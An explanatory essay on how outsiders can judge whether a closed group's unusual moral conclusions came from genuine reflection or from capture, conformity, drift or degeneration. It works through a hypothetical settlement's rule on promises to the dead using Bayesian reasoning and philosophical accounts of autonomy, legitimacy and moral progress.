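# Telling legitimate moral reflection from drift or capture in closed groups

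## Why is it hard to judge a closed group's moral change from outside?

A closed group is one whose members deliberate mostly with each other and exchange few arguments or people with the outside. Over the years, such groups sometimes arrive at moral views that everyone else finds strange, as religious orders, utopian colonies and political undergrounds have done. Outsiders then have to decide how to judge the new view, usually without access to the arguments and experiences that moved the group (its insider reasons). Research on this problem draws on social psychology, philosophical work on moral progress, and the epistemology of disagreement, which studies how a person should respond on learning that others believe otherwise.

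The same question arises for simulated deliberation. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would have an AI follow the conclusions that emulated people reach after reflecting in isolation. Someone would then have to decide whether to trust those conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, a settlement of 200 people has had no visitors for thirty years. The settlers then send out a letter saying that promises to the dead bind as strongly as promises to the living. On this view, a woman who promised her dying father never to sell the lower field may not sell it now, even if her children need the money, just as she could not if he were alive and objected. Every settler is sure of this, but they give no reasons in the letter.

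The view is odd but not absurd. Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues that a promise can bind a person directly to someone who cannot acknowledge it. Other philosophers doubt that the usual account, on which a promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it, can extend to the dead. So an outsider has no settled opinion to check the letter against.

### Five histories behind one letter

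At least five different histories could have produced the announcement:

- Moral learning. Thirty years of quarrels over wills and last wishes taught the settlers something about why promises bind at all, and they followed the argument where it led.
- Capture, a change that a person, faction or outside agent steers past the members' own judgement. One family holds most of the land through deathbed grants, and the same family runs the school.
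- Conformity pressure, the pull towards the group's view that comes from wanting approval or fearing sanctions. Plenty of settlers have doubts, but nobody wants to be the one at the burial who seems ready to cheat a dead parent.
- Drift, which is change by chance, copying or fashion, with no reasons and nobody steering. A line in the funeral service was once a figure of speech. Children took it literally and later taught it to their own.
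- Degeneration, the loss of moral standards or of the ability to reason about them. The settlers used to know a dozen circumstances in which a promise lapses. They have forgotten the exceptions, and nobody can now explain why death should be one.

All five processes end in unanimity, so agreement doesn't show which one occurred. Members may agree because a good argument persuaded them, because they all learned from one teacher, or because doubters are afraid to speak. They may also agree because, after enough drift, no one remembers the alternative, or because, after enough degeneration, no one can formulate the objection. Their confidence is equally weak evidence. The settlers may say they can feel how much they have learned since the early days, but people who judge their past views by how far they are from their present ones will see steady improvement even if those views wandered at random.

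Experiments give some indication of how much agreement conformity pressure alone can produce. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment, a subject judges the length of lines after several confederates of the experimenter have given a wrong answer aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it with five confederates to each naive subject and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. On political statements, which can't be checked by measurement, the conformity rate was 38%. These rates are far from unanimity, but they come from a short laboratory session, and the settlers have spent thirty years with neighbours they depend on for food. People can also agree in public while doubting in private. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's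 entry *Progress*, describes social norms that people follow mainly because they think other members expect it, even where they privately see no value in the practice.

The histories can also combine. For example, the landowning family might start the change and conformity might then spread it. Knowing how the settlers came to the view also doesn't establish whether it is right, since a captured settlement might have reached a true view about the dead by luck. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a process of moral change legitimate.

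Better records might not remove the difficulty. Much of the world has moved towards liberal values over the past few centuries, and scholars still disagree about why, even though the change is well documented. The philosopher Michael Huemer infers that these values are true, because he thinks their truth would best explain such a coherent shift. Nathan Cofnas attributes the shift to self-interest and to the empathy that prosperous, peaceful societies encourage, and argues that neither tracks moral truth. A letter from an isolated village provides far less evidence, so it will also be open to both interpretations.

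### Strange insights and sincere corruption

An outsider may wrongly dismiss a moral insight because it is strange. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to take this error seriously. First, most societies, past and present, have been guilty of grave wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably is too. Second, present practices could be horribly wrong in so many distinct ways that, even if each is unlikely, there is a considerable chance that at least one is real. Williams gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but still crucified people and owned slaves. The wrong our own society fails to recognise could be something like breaking faith with the dead.

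It could, but the argument gives the settlers very little support, because it only makes it likely that *some* strange moral claim is correct, and there are a great many such claims. It does show that a moral claim's strangeness isn't enough to refute it.

The opposite error is to accept a corrupted view because the people who hold it are sincere. Sincerity is easy to mistake for evidence of good reasoning because we tend to assume that manipulation involves a liar, but the settlement may no longer have one. Children taught by the landowning family believe what they learned, and the family may well believe it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson traces much moral blindness to unaccountable power, which works through ordinary cognitive biases and needs no deceit. The settlers' ability to argue for their view would also be weak evidence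 of good reasoning, since research on rationalisation finds that people often look for reasons to support judgements they have already made.

An outsider who demands more before accepting a strange view will accept fewer corrupted views but also reject more insights. Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To make fewer mistakes overall, the outsider needs observations that would differ depending on which of the five histories occurred.

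### Why the conclusion cannot settle it

The settlers think promises to the dead bind like promises to the living. An outsider who disagrees may be tempted to conclude from that alone that something must have gone wrong in the settlement.

This reasoning violates a principle that Christensen (2011) calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When I decide whether someone's disagreement should change my view, I should assess their reliability on the disputed question without relying on the reasoning that led me to my own answer. Otherwise I could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that they disagree with me and I am right.

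Judging a group by whether its views sound wrong is especially unreliable for moral change, because real progress would sound wrong too. The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that people cannot grasp some moral reasons without the right history. His example is the case for political liberalism, which he thinks nobody living under feudalism could have reached through good reasoning or imagination. A feudal visitor to a modern city would take its freedom of religion for collapse. *Moral Feelings Moral Reality and Moral Progress*, a review in Philosophy Now, describes Nagel's view that some moral truths could not have been recognised earlier than they were. If he is right, outsiders should expect a closed group that had made moral progress to sound wrong to them.

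A related complaint is that all talk of moral progress is circular, because we judge the past by today's standards and so find today better. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that the reader, on reflection, considers improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they rest on better knowledge and reasoning. He thinks most readers will count the growing acceptance of homosexuality as one. This is a fair answer for people looking back over their own society's history, because they know the reasons for the change, but it doesn't help an outsider who is looking at the settlement and doesn't know them.

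The outsider probably can't set the content of the view aside completely. If the settlers had written that it is right to starve the old, most people would feel entitled to count that against them. Independence is also hard to state without unwelcome results. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's wording and defends a revised one.

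Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, accepts Independence for the sake of argument and argues that deeper disagreement can give you less reason to revise your view. Suppose you disagree about abortion with Ann, who shares all your other moral views, and with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who shares none. Ann's disagreement should trouble you more, because you can set abortion aside and still have plenty of common ground on which to judge that she is generally sensible. If you set aside everything you dispute with Clarisse, you have no common ground left on which to judge her. You therefore have no good reason to think she is as reliable as you are, and Vavova concludes that you need not revise your view.

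A settlement that differs from its neighbours only about the dead is in Ann's position, and its disagreement carries some weight. One that has rebuilt its whole morality over thirty years is closer to Clarisse's. An outsider may then keep their own opinion, but they have no independent ground for judging the settlers either reliable or unreliable. The longer and more thoroughly a group has reflected, the less a stranger can learn from its conclusions about how well it reflected.

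### What a mark is, and what it weighs

What remains is evidence about the process. Call an observation a *mark* if it is more likely under one explanation of the group's change than under another. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the effect on the outsider's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(mark if capture) / P(mark if reflection)

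"Reflection" here means that the settlers learned something by thinking it through. Suppose that before hearing how the settlers voted, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of capture and an 80% chance of reflection. Suppose also that a captured settlement would be unanimous with probability 0.6 and a reflective one with probability 0.2. Unanimity is then three times as likely under capture as under reflection, so learning that the vote was unanimous raises the odds of capture from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

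Of 100 hypothetical settlements, 20 are captured and 80 are reflective. Votes are unanimous in 12 of the captured settlements and 16 of the reflective ones. A unanimous settlement therefore has a 43% chance of being captured (12 of 28). That is more than double the 20% rate among all settlements, but reflection is still more likely. Votes are split in the other 8 captured settlements and 64 reflective ones, so a settlement with a split vote has an 11% chance of being captured.

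The numbers are invented, and nobody has a register of real settlements with known histories from which to get better ones. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that an outsider needs to compare how common a feature is in captured groups with how common it is in reflective ones. Sincerity is typical of captured groups, but it is just as typical of reflective ones, so its ratio is about 1 and it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart.

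Comparing only two explanations can also mislead, because a third may fit better than either, as the textbook chapter *When Data Doesn't Convince* points out. If the example also includes conformity pressure, the prior weights might be 4 for reflection, 1 for capture and 3 for conformity, with a 0.7 probability that a group settling a question through conformity votes unanimously. After the unanimous vote, conformity has a probability of 60%, reflection 23% and capture 17%. The odds of capture against reflection are still 3 to 4, but conformity is now more likely than the two combined.

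Suppose the outsider also notices that the settlers are extremely confident and that they all explain the rule in nearly the same words. Each of these signs, taken alone, is also three times as likely under capture as under reflection. The outsider can multiply the three ratios only if the signs are independent of one another under both capture and reflection. In that case, 3 × 3 × 3 would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 27 to 4, an 87% chance of capture.

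That is valid only if the marks occur independently of each other within each explanation. Here they almost certainly don't. People grow confident when everyone around them agrees, however the agreement came about; *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) cites human studies in which social influence raised confidence without making the group more accurate. And 200 people who have discussed one subject for years will end up using the same phrases. The outsider's ratio for confidence should therefore compare its probability under capture with its probability under reflection, *given* that the settlers are already known to be unanimous. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and confidence adds no evidence. If the same is true of the shared wording, the right answer is still 43%.

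An outsider can make the same mistake in the settlers' favour by counting them as 200 separate witnesses. Agreement is informative only under assumptions about how independent the underlying judgements are. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that when people repeat a claim to each other, consensus can increase without any new evidence.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models how a rare bias can undermine unanimous testimony in a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased one, say because the suspect stands out, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks when five witnesses all agree, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence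 of guilt than three. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 tries, so a hidden bias starts to look like the better explanation for their agreement. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously condemned him.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, did not believe that more agreeing witnesses could push the probability of guilt down to 50%, and suspected an independence assumption in the model. The extreme result does depend on the set-up. Gunn and colleagues assume that bias affects all the witnesses or none, and that a biased line-up carries no information about guilt. In a parallel example about testing whether a Roman pot was made in Britain or Italy, they note that confidence eventually rises again if the faulty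 test keeps a little accuracy. Their figures therefore should not be applied to a settlement, but a possible common cause still limits how much agreement can prove, however many people agree.

Unanimity is suspicious only when honest people are likely to disagree. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, notes in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, nobody would be surprised that they all identified the same man. The settlers may be more like those hostages than like passers-by at a crime. They have lived with promises to the dead for thirty years, and perhaps the answer is obvious to anyone who has. If so, a reflective settlement might be unanimous with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the chance of capture after a unanimous vote would be 23%, barely higher than before the vote. An outsider can't choose between 0.2 and 0.5 without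 knowing how hard the question is for someone with the settlers' reasons, which the outsider doesn't have.

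## What makes a change in a group's values legitimate?

An outsider looking for signs of capture needs some idea of what is wrong with it. Most accounts find the fault in how the group's values changed. The fault can't be that the group reached a false conclusion, because honest groups sometimes do that too, and captured groups are sometimes right. On these accounts, a change of values is *legitimate* if it came about in a way that respected the judgement of the people who changed, whatever they ended up valuing.

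Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. The *value change problem*, as Ammann calls it, is to make sure that these systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones.

Two of Ammann's examples are about people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring, but a friend loves it and he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively, struggles at first, and eventually comes to love the music. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Most people think something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the objection can't be to the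 taste itself.

### Self-determination

Ammann's own criterion is how far people determine the change themselves, including whether they can slow, halt or redirect it once it has begun. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. A third character, Finley, comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm shows him or her weeks of videos about it. Finley never went looking for jazz, and the algorithm exploits some weaknesses of human psychology, but it does not involve drugging anyone. Ammann counts this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

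An outsider could observe part of this by finding evidence of drugs, locked doors, or members who turned back halfway and came to no harm. But if nobody ever turned back, the outsider has to know whether anyone who wanted to could have done so, which is a counterfactual. Daniel's early suspicion that jazz was worth the effort is a typical insider reason, and it is also invisible from outside. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such a suspicion a proleptic reason, an indirect grasp of a good that one can't yet fully appreciate.

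In one of two objections that readers raised to Ammann's essay, you are offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes you 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so you might sign a contract now that stops your later self from taking more. Your later self may then object to the contract, even though you put yourself in that position knowingly. It isn't clear whether respecting self-determination means siding with the person who signed or the person who now wants to be released.

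Closed groups face this problem whenever founders bind their successors. The settlers' rule about the dead is an example. The woman who promised her father never to sell the lower field made a choice about her own future that she can't now change.

The other objection is that a person might endorse a change that nobody could halt midway. The reader compares this to crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping would be dangerous. If you approve of such a change beforehand, and would also approve of it after unlimited information and reflection (your *full-consideration attitude*), it seems odd to call it unacceptable just because you couldn't stop partway.

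Ammann sees the appeal of this objection but doubts that each person has a single attitude they would reach on full consideration, and doesn't know how anyone could consult it. Ammann also accepts that the criterion has a drawback, since it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people had some way to back out. Any captor can claim that a captive would have agreed anyway, so an outsider has good reason to side with Ammann here. Still, the objection shows that an illegitimate change can be welcome.

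The value change problem also covers changes that fail to happen. Ammann borrows the idea of *value collapse* from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. It occurs when people replace a rich value with a simple, explicit version and stop noticing what that version leaves out. Students who chase grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. If the settlers reduced a dozen subtle customs about promising to one sentence that children recite, they might lose the means to correct it, even though nobody had forced anything on them. An outsider who looks only for suspicious changes would not notice that a group had become unable to change.

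### When the teachers benefit from the lesson

Ammann's criterion leaves out who gains from a change. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) makes this question central for beliefs that justify somebody's power. His *critical theory principle* is that when people accept a justification of someone's power over them, their acceptance does not count if that same power produced it. Williams thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because it is difficult to decide when power has produced a belief in the relevant sense.

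Williams works on that difficulty in "Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique", a chapter of his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. The fact that someone's power caused a belief can't be enough to discredit it. Most people believe in arithmetic because of compulsory schooling, and that is no reason to doubt arithmetic. Showing that a belief suits the powerful isn't enough either, because a critic who infers from this that their power explains the belief has assumed what needed to be shown.

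Williams therefore asks whether the believers themselves would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. The answer depends on what else they believe while they reflect. If they keep all their present beliefs, almost any belief will pass this test, but if they adopt a wholly external standpoint, the test adds nothing to ordinary outside criticism. So Williams has them start from what they now believe and criticise it step by step.

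The settlement gives a case to try this on. Suppose the landowning family, which got its land through deathbed grants, runs the school because a dying founder asked it to. The settlers might then reason as follows:

1. They begin by believing that promises to the dead bind, and that the family therefore holds its land and its position justly.
2. They realise that they believe this only because the family's school taught it to them.
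3. They realise that the family's authority to teach it rests on the same belief, since a promise to a dead man is what put the family in charge of the school.
4. They realise that there is a perfectly good explanation of why the family believes it, whether or not it is true. The belief keeps the land in the family.

By the end, the lessons no longer give the settlers any evidence for the rule. This is true even if the family is sincere, because step 4 explains sincere belief as well as it explains lying. Arithmetic lessons still provide evidence under the same scrutiny, because teachers have no obvious motive to teach false sums and students can learn from the lessons how to check a sum without the teacher.

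Williams concludes that, in matters of justice, once the disadvantaged lose their reason to accept the arrangement, they have reason to reject it, since all that remains is one party's power over another. A weaker conclusion seems right for the moral rule itself. The settlers have lost their reason to believe that promises to the dead are binding, but that doesn't give them a reason to believe they aren't.

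An outsider could largely check step 4, because land registers and school accounts show who gains. Step 3 is partly checkable too, if the teachers say where their authority comes from. Step 2 is harder because the word "only" makes it a claim about what the settlers would believe if they had gone to a different school. Some of them may have grounds of their own. A man who broke his word to his dead mother and found that he couldn't live with it has an insider reason that doesn't appear in public records. The outsider can thus establish that the teachers benefit and that the justification looks circular, but not that the settlers have nothing else to go on. The benefit alone is probably a weak sign of capture, because teachers and elders in honest communities also tend to benefit from being believed.

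Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a ban on circular reasoning, in which people trust a source because that source says they should. Aytac describes a ruler who discriminates against a minority. The majority bonds with the ruler over this and accepts the ruler's authority purely out of group loyalty. The principle disqualifies their acceptance because the ruler's power produced it, yet nobody coerced them. Aytac compares them to a citizen who grows careless about her safety after the police arrest an attacker. Police power influenced her without being used on her. Aytac would therefore apply the principle only when the power is exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question.

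Something similar could happen in the settlement. Suppose the family once expelled three households for selling inherited fields, and the settlers who stayed began to think of themselves as the people who keep faith. Under Aytac's condition, the family might not count as dominating them, although an expulsion also warns those who remain. Whether the family dominates them matters a good deal for Aytac's subject, which is when a state dominates its citizens, but it matters less when deciding how much weight to give the settlers' opinion, because a belief that rests on group loyalty has no independent support even if nobody was coerced into it.

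Elsa is a difficult case for Williams's revised test. If she learned exactly what the cult did to her, she might be horrified and still love jazz, because her love of it doesn't rest on anything the leaders told her. She would then pass the test. Williams designed it for beliefs that people hold on someone's authority, and it works less well for tastes and attachments.

### Would they approve of how it happened?

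Philosophers of personal autonomy address cases like Elsa's when they ask what makes a desire or value a person's own. Many of their examples involve "psychological twins", which *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes as two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One twin developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other. If only the first twin's values are her own, the explanation must lie in the twins' histories, because their present minds are the same.

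John Christman proposed a historical account of this kind in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

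Christman first wrote about desires, but *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, extended the account to values and character traits. Daniel easily passes Christman's test because he watched his taste develop and encouraged it. Elsa fails if the drugs kept her from resisting.

A more skilful cult could cause more trouble by teaching Elsa to love jazz and also to admire the cult's methods, so that she looks back on her conversion with gratitude. Weimer notes that a manipulator can do this without destroying the victim's capacity for self-reflection. He can put the implanted values at the centre of her identity, and she will then use them to judge everything else about herself. Elsa would therefore judge her conversion by the values it gave her.

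Christman later moved to a hypothetical test, under which a value is a person's own only if she would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it arose. His 2009 version also requires that nothing distorts this reflection. Weimer objects that a person's response would depend only on her present mind, so the test couldn't distinguish two people with identical present minds. The distortion requirement might distinguish them, but only if someone can identify a distortion without relying on the victim's opinion of it.

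Alfred Mele's account relies less on the person's approval. According to Weimer, Mele holds that someone is compelled to have a value if the way she acquired it bypassed her capacities to control her mental life and left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include rationally assessing and revising her values. On this account, Elsa's gratitude doesn't settle whether her new values were compelled, because the drugs bypassed her judgement regardless of what she now thinks of them.

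Mele also thinks that a person can develop a desire autonomously but stop possessing it autonomously over time. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to make herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to lose the craving, but can't. The same could be true of founders who freely took a vow thirty years ago and would now drop it if they could.

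An outsider can observe more here than in Christman's accounts. Methods that bypass judgement, such as drugging people or depriving them of sleep, are physical events with witnesses. Former members show whether people can give up the value, although their behaviour is hard to interpret. If settlers who move to the city sell their parents' fields within a year, they could evidently give up the rule. That counts against compulsion, but it also suggests that only their neighbours' opinion had made them follow it.

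Subtler methods of influence are harder for outsiders to detect. *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) argues that none of the main accounts of autonomy explains what is wrong with a subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination, in which people reflectively endorse the views that others have led them to adopt. To fix this, the paper proposes a condition on the person's emotional state and emotional dependencies. For example, a version of Elsa's cult might use no drugs, and its members might simply be the only people who are ever kind to her. Outsiders could see that she has no other friends, but they couldn't tell how much her views depended on her need for these ones.

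All these accounts concern individuals, but a group's values can change without any individual changing their mind. Over thirty years, the settlers who doubted the rule might have left or died, while the children grew up knowing nothing else. No adult's judgement would have been bypassed. An outsider would have to ask separately how the founders came to accept the rule, why the doubters left and how the children learned it, and might judge each differently.

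### Discussion free from coercion

Groups, unlike Daniel, mostly change their values by talking. Williams examines an account by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that is built around discussion. In Habermas's *ideal speech situation*, no one holds improper power over anyone else. A belief is sound if people could have accepted it under those conditions. Raymond Geuss, whom Williams quotes, paraphrases the idea as what everyone would agree on if they discussed all of human experience, free from coercion, for an indefinite time. One can then detect distortion in a real society by comparing its beliefs with those that free discussion would have produced.

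Daniel's conversations with his friend come reasonably close to the ideal, while Elsa's instruction is far from it. If Daniel had said that jazz still bored him, his friend would have gone to concerts without him.

No real group fully meets the standard. People run out of time, and Aytac cites work on how deadlines and group loyalties distort political judgement. In a settlement of 200, you may also depend on the person you contradict, for example to lend you a plough. Williams makes a deeper objection that would apply even without these pressures, which is that persuasion is itself a form of power, even when it is rational and kind. Habermas wants to exclude only *improper* power, but Williams sees no reason to think that anyone can define improper power in general terms before the conversation starts. For example, a remark that counts as bullying in a seminar may be ordinary frankness between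 sisters.

Even so, the ideal gives an outsider things to look for in the actual discussion, such as who may speak at meetings and what happens to people who dissent. An outsider who instead tries to work out what the 200 settlers would have agreed on in a perfectly free discussion with unlimited time will probably end up relying on their own opinion about promises to the dead.

### Learning to want what is available

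People can also adjust their values to their circumstances without anyone teaching them or arguing with them. Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*. His model was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. In the settlement, a woman who can't sell the lower field may gradually stop wanting to, and then sincerely praise the rule that forbids it.

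An outsider can see that a woman has few options, but not whether she adjusted to them without noticing or accepted them after reflection. Martha Nussbaum avoids that question by measuring people's lives against a list of capabilities she thinks everyone needs, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. Serene Khader looks for preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that people would probably change under better ones. She does not assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy.

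Nussbaum's and Khader's tests depend partly on what people end up with, not only on process, which makes them easier to apply from outside. But an outsider who uses them has to bring in a view of what a good life contains, which is risky when the settlers may have learned something about that. The risk is smaller when the outsider is judging malnutrition than when judging a field left unsold.

### Everyone was brought up somehow

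All of these accounts face the objection that if influence without reasons makes values illegitimate, then everyone's values are illegitimate, including the outsider's, because everyone's moral education starts with such influence. Parents praise, scold and set an example long before a child can weigh a reason. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) trace the deliberate version of this practice to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and note that modern institutions still treat instilling fairness and tolerance as part of their job. Williams, who calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction", observes that pupils often start school under some kind of coercion, and that a good teacher replaces it with other powers of persuasion.

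One response is to accept that history doesn't matter. Weimer reads the philosopher Harry Frankfurt as denying that the psychological twins differ in any way that needs explaining. On that view, Elsa's love of jazz is as much her own as Daniel's. This view is consistent, but it gives up a judgement about Elsa that most people were confident of.

Another response is to distinguish education from indoctrination by whose will is at work. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) uses that distinction to argue that a manipulated person is more subject to a foreign will than ordinary people are, even though other people shaped both. This fits the contrast between a mother who teaches her son to keep his word and a landowner who teaches it to his tenants' sons so that they won't contest a will. But the two might use the same words and rewards, and then an outsider could tell them apart only by their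 motives.

The more useful reply for an outsider is that an upbringing without arguments can be legitimate if it produces adults who can argue against what they were taught. Williams's arithmetic teacher gives pupils a way to check the teacher. A child whose first lessons gave no reasons can also later acquire the capacities for revising one's values that Mele describes and the ability to change course that Ammann describes.

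This doesn't fully solve the problem of installed approval, because upbringing also supplies the standards people use to criticise their upbringing. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to keep changes in people's values "reflectively endorsed", among other conditions, and a thorough indoctrinator could satisfy that condition. But indoctrination that thorough is hard to achieve, and people's behaviour shows whether they can criticise what they were taught. An outsider could ask the settlement's older pupils for the best argument against the rule about the dead, and find out whether any former pupil ever rejected the rule and kept living there on good terms with the family.

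## Do theories of moral progress give outsiders a test?

A group can change its values legitimately and still end up mistaken, so an outsider also needs to ask whether the change was for the better. Philosophers call such improvement *moral progress*. Any shift in members' moral views or behaviour changes the group's morality, but it counts as progress only if the new views or behaviour are better, whatever process produced them.

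Some philosophers also consider how a change came about when judging whether it is moral progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell speak of moral progress "in the robust sense" only where people exercised or improved their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning. They call other changes for the better improvements from a moral point of view. One of their examples is the Roman emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended citizenship to all free men in Roman territory. Many people gained, but some historians suspect that he only wanted to quell unrest, raise taxes or find more soldiers. Homicide rates in Europe have also fallen about fiftyfold since 1450, but if they fell because kings punished killers and traders profited from peace, the fall didn't require anyone to become more moral.

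Like Caracalla, the landowning family could have done some good while serving its own interests. It could have imposed the rule about the dead to keep its land and happened to leave everyone with a truer view of promises. Evidence that the rule did some good therefore wouldn't rule out a selfish motive.

### Criteria that need no agreement about what is right

Philosophers have proposed roughly six kinds of criteria for moral progress. They differ in how much an outsider must know or assume to use them.

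| Kind | A change is progress if | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | morality covers more beings, forbids more acts or allows fewer excuses | a record of the rules before and after |
| Quantitative | people do what is right more often, or live up to their own beliefs more closely | a view of what is right, unless the outsider measures people only against their own beliefs |
| Qualitative | people act more from duty and less from self-interest | access to motives, which are often unclear even to those who have them |
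| Functional | morality does its job better | a theory of what morality is for |
| Epistemic | moral beliefs are nearer the truth, or people understand moral concepts more deeply | access to the truth, or a measure of depth |
| Substantive | the new state of affairs is better by some stated moral standard | agreement on the standard |

Most everyday judgements of progress rest on substantive criteria, which help least here. Ruth Macklin, for example, measures progress by how little a society tolerates suffering and how far it recognises human dignity. The settlers could accept both principles and add that breaking faith with the dead offends the dignity of the dead.

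Formal criteria are the easiest to apply, and the settlers pass all of them. They now count the dead among those they owe something to, consider it wrong to sell certain fields, and accept fewer excuses for breaking a promise. But they would also pass if they had simply forgotten which circumstances used to release people from a promise. An outsider relying on formal criteria would then mistake degeneration for progress. Comparing people's conduct with their own beliefs has a similar weakness, since a settlement that watches its members closely will show very little hypocrisy.

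Part of the philosopher Philip Kitcher's functional account also looks neutral. He thinks our ancestors developed rules because they often failed to take account of each other's wishes, which made it hard to live together. Much moral progress, in his view, consists in remedying such failures better. The rule about the dead could be such a remedy if it lets old people die trusting their children. But Kitcher also derives from this function an ideal of deliberation that is sensitive to every human being's desires, and plenty of societies would dispute that ideal.

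### Who takes part

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can tell that a change of norms is progress without assuming the answer we prefer. She replies that if a society changed through learning or discovery, we have some reason to think the outcome is progress. The two processes she describes are the reduction of bias and "experiments in living", where people try out a norm and see how it goes.

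She thinks good arguments rarely cure the moral blindness that comes with unaccountable power, so the powerful have to face challenges from the people they dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her alternative to argument as contentious politics, meaning social movements and sometimes violent resistance. These unsettle a norm enough to make people reflect on it instead of rationalising it.

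Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, draws her evidence from Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to work out what free labour would mean after emancipation. Many white abolitionists were right about slavery but understood freedom less well than the people who had been denied it. Freed people fought over the terms of their labour, and the resulting arrangements gave them more freedom than those abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have done.

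Buchanan and Powell add an illustration from Alexis de Tocqueville, who quotes a letter that an aristocratic Frenchwoman wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as a fond grandmother, then mentions in passing that one of her neighbours, the leader of a tax protest, has been broken on the wheel and that others will hang. She approves of the example. Inequality can also create false evidence that seems to justify it. If a society bars women from all but the most basic schooling, its members will see few learned women and may conclude that women can't learn.

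In the settlement, the heirs who can't sell have the most to complain about. An outsider could ask whether an heir has ever challenged the family in public and forced it to defend or amend the rule. If no heir could do so, the settlers probably didn't learn the rule in Anderson's way. Frequent open quarrels would be weaker evidence that they did, because contention also accompanies changes for the worse. Anderson's cases come from a change that nearly everyone now approves of, so they can't show how often contention leads people to worse moral views.

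Kitcher proposes an ideal conversation instead. In his view, a moral problem exists, at least apparently, when a person or group resents their situation. The justified solution is the one that everyone affected would endorse if they discussed it with full information and mutual sympathy. An outsider can't observe that conversation, or the free and endless discussion that Habermas describes. Resentment is easier to observe, but a woman who has talked herself out of wanting to sell her field won't show any.

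The settlement also shows how hard it can be to decide who belongs in the conversation. If the dead count as affected, someone has to speak for them, and they will presumably want their promises kept. If they don't count, the heirs' complaints weigh much more. The settlers and the outsider disagree about whether the dead have a claim on us, so the outsider can't decide whom to include without taking a side. It would help to include the old, who can speak for themselves and will die fairly soon. They would give the rule some support even if the dead have no claims.

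### The conditions in which a view forms

Buchanan and Powell mostly write about *inclusive* moralities, which give moral standing to people outside the group and to some animals. They reject the idea that evolution has made us permanently tribal. On their account, inclusive attitudes can develop where people are reasonably safe and comfortable and feel that they are, while people who feel threatened tend to focus their moral concern more on their own group.

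Survey data fit part of this. In *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, Charlie Blunden discusses the World Values Survey, which has asked people in almost 100 countries about their values over 40 years. One set of questions covers freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance. People's wealth, education and access to information from their fellow citizens predict a society's support for these values better than its region or main religion does.

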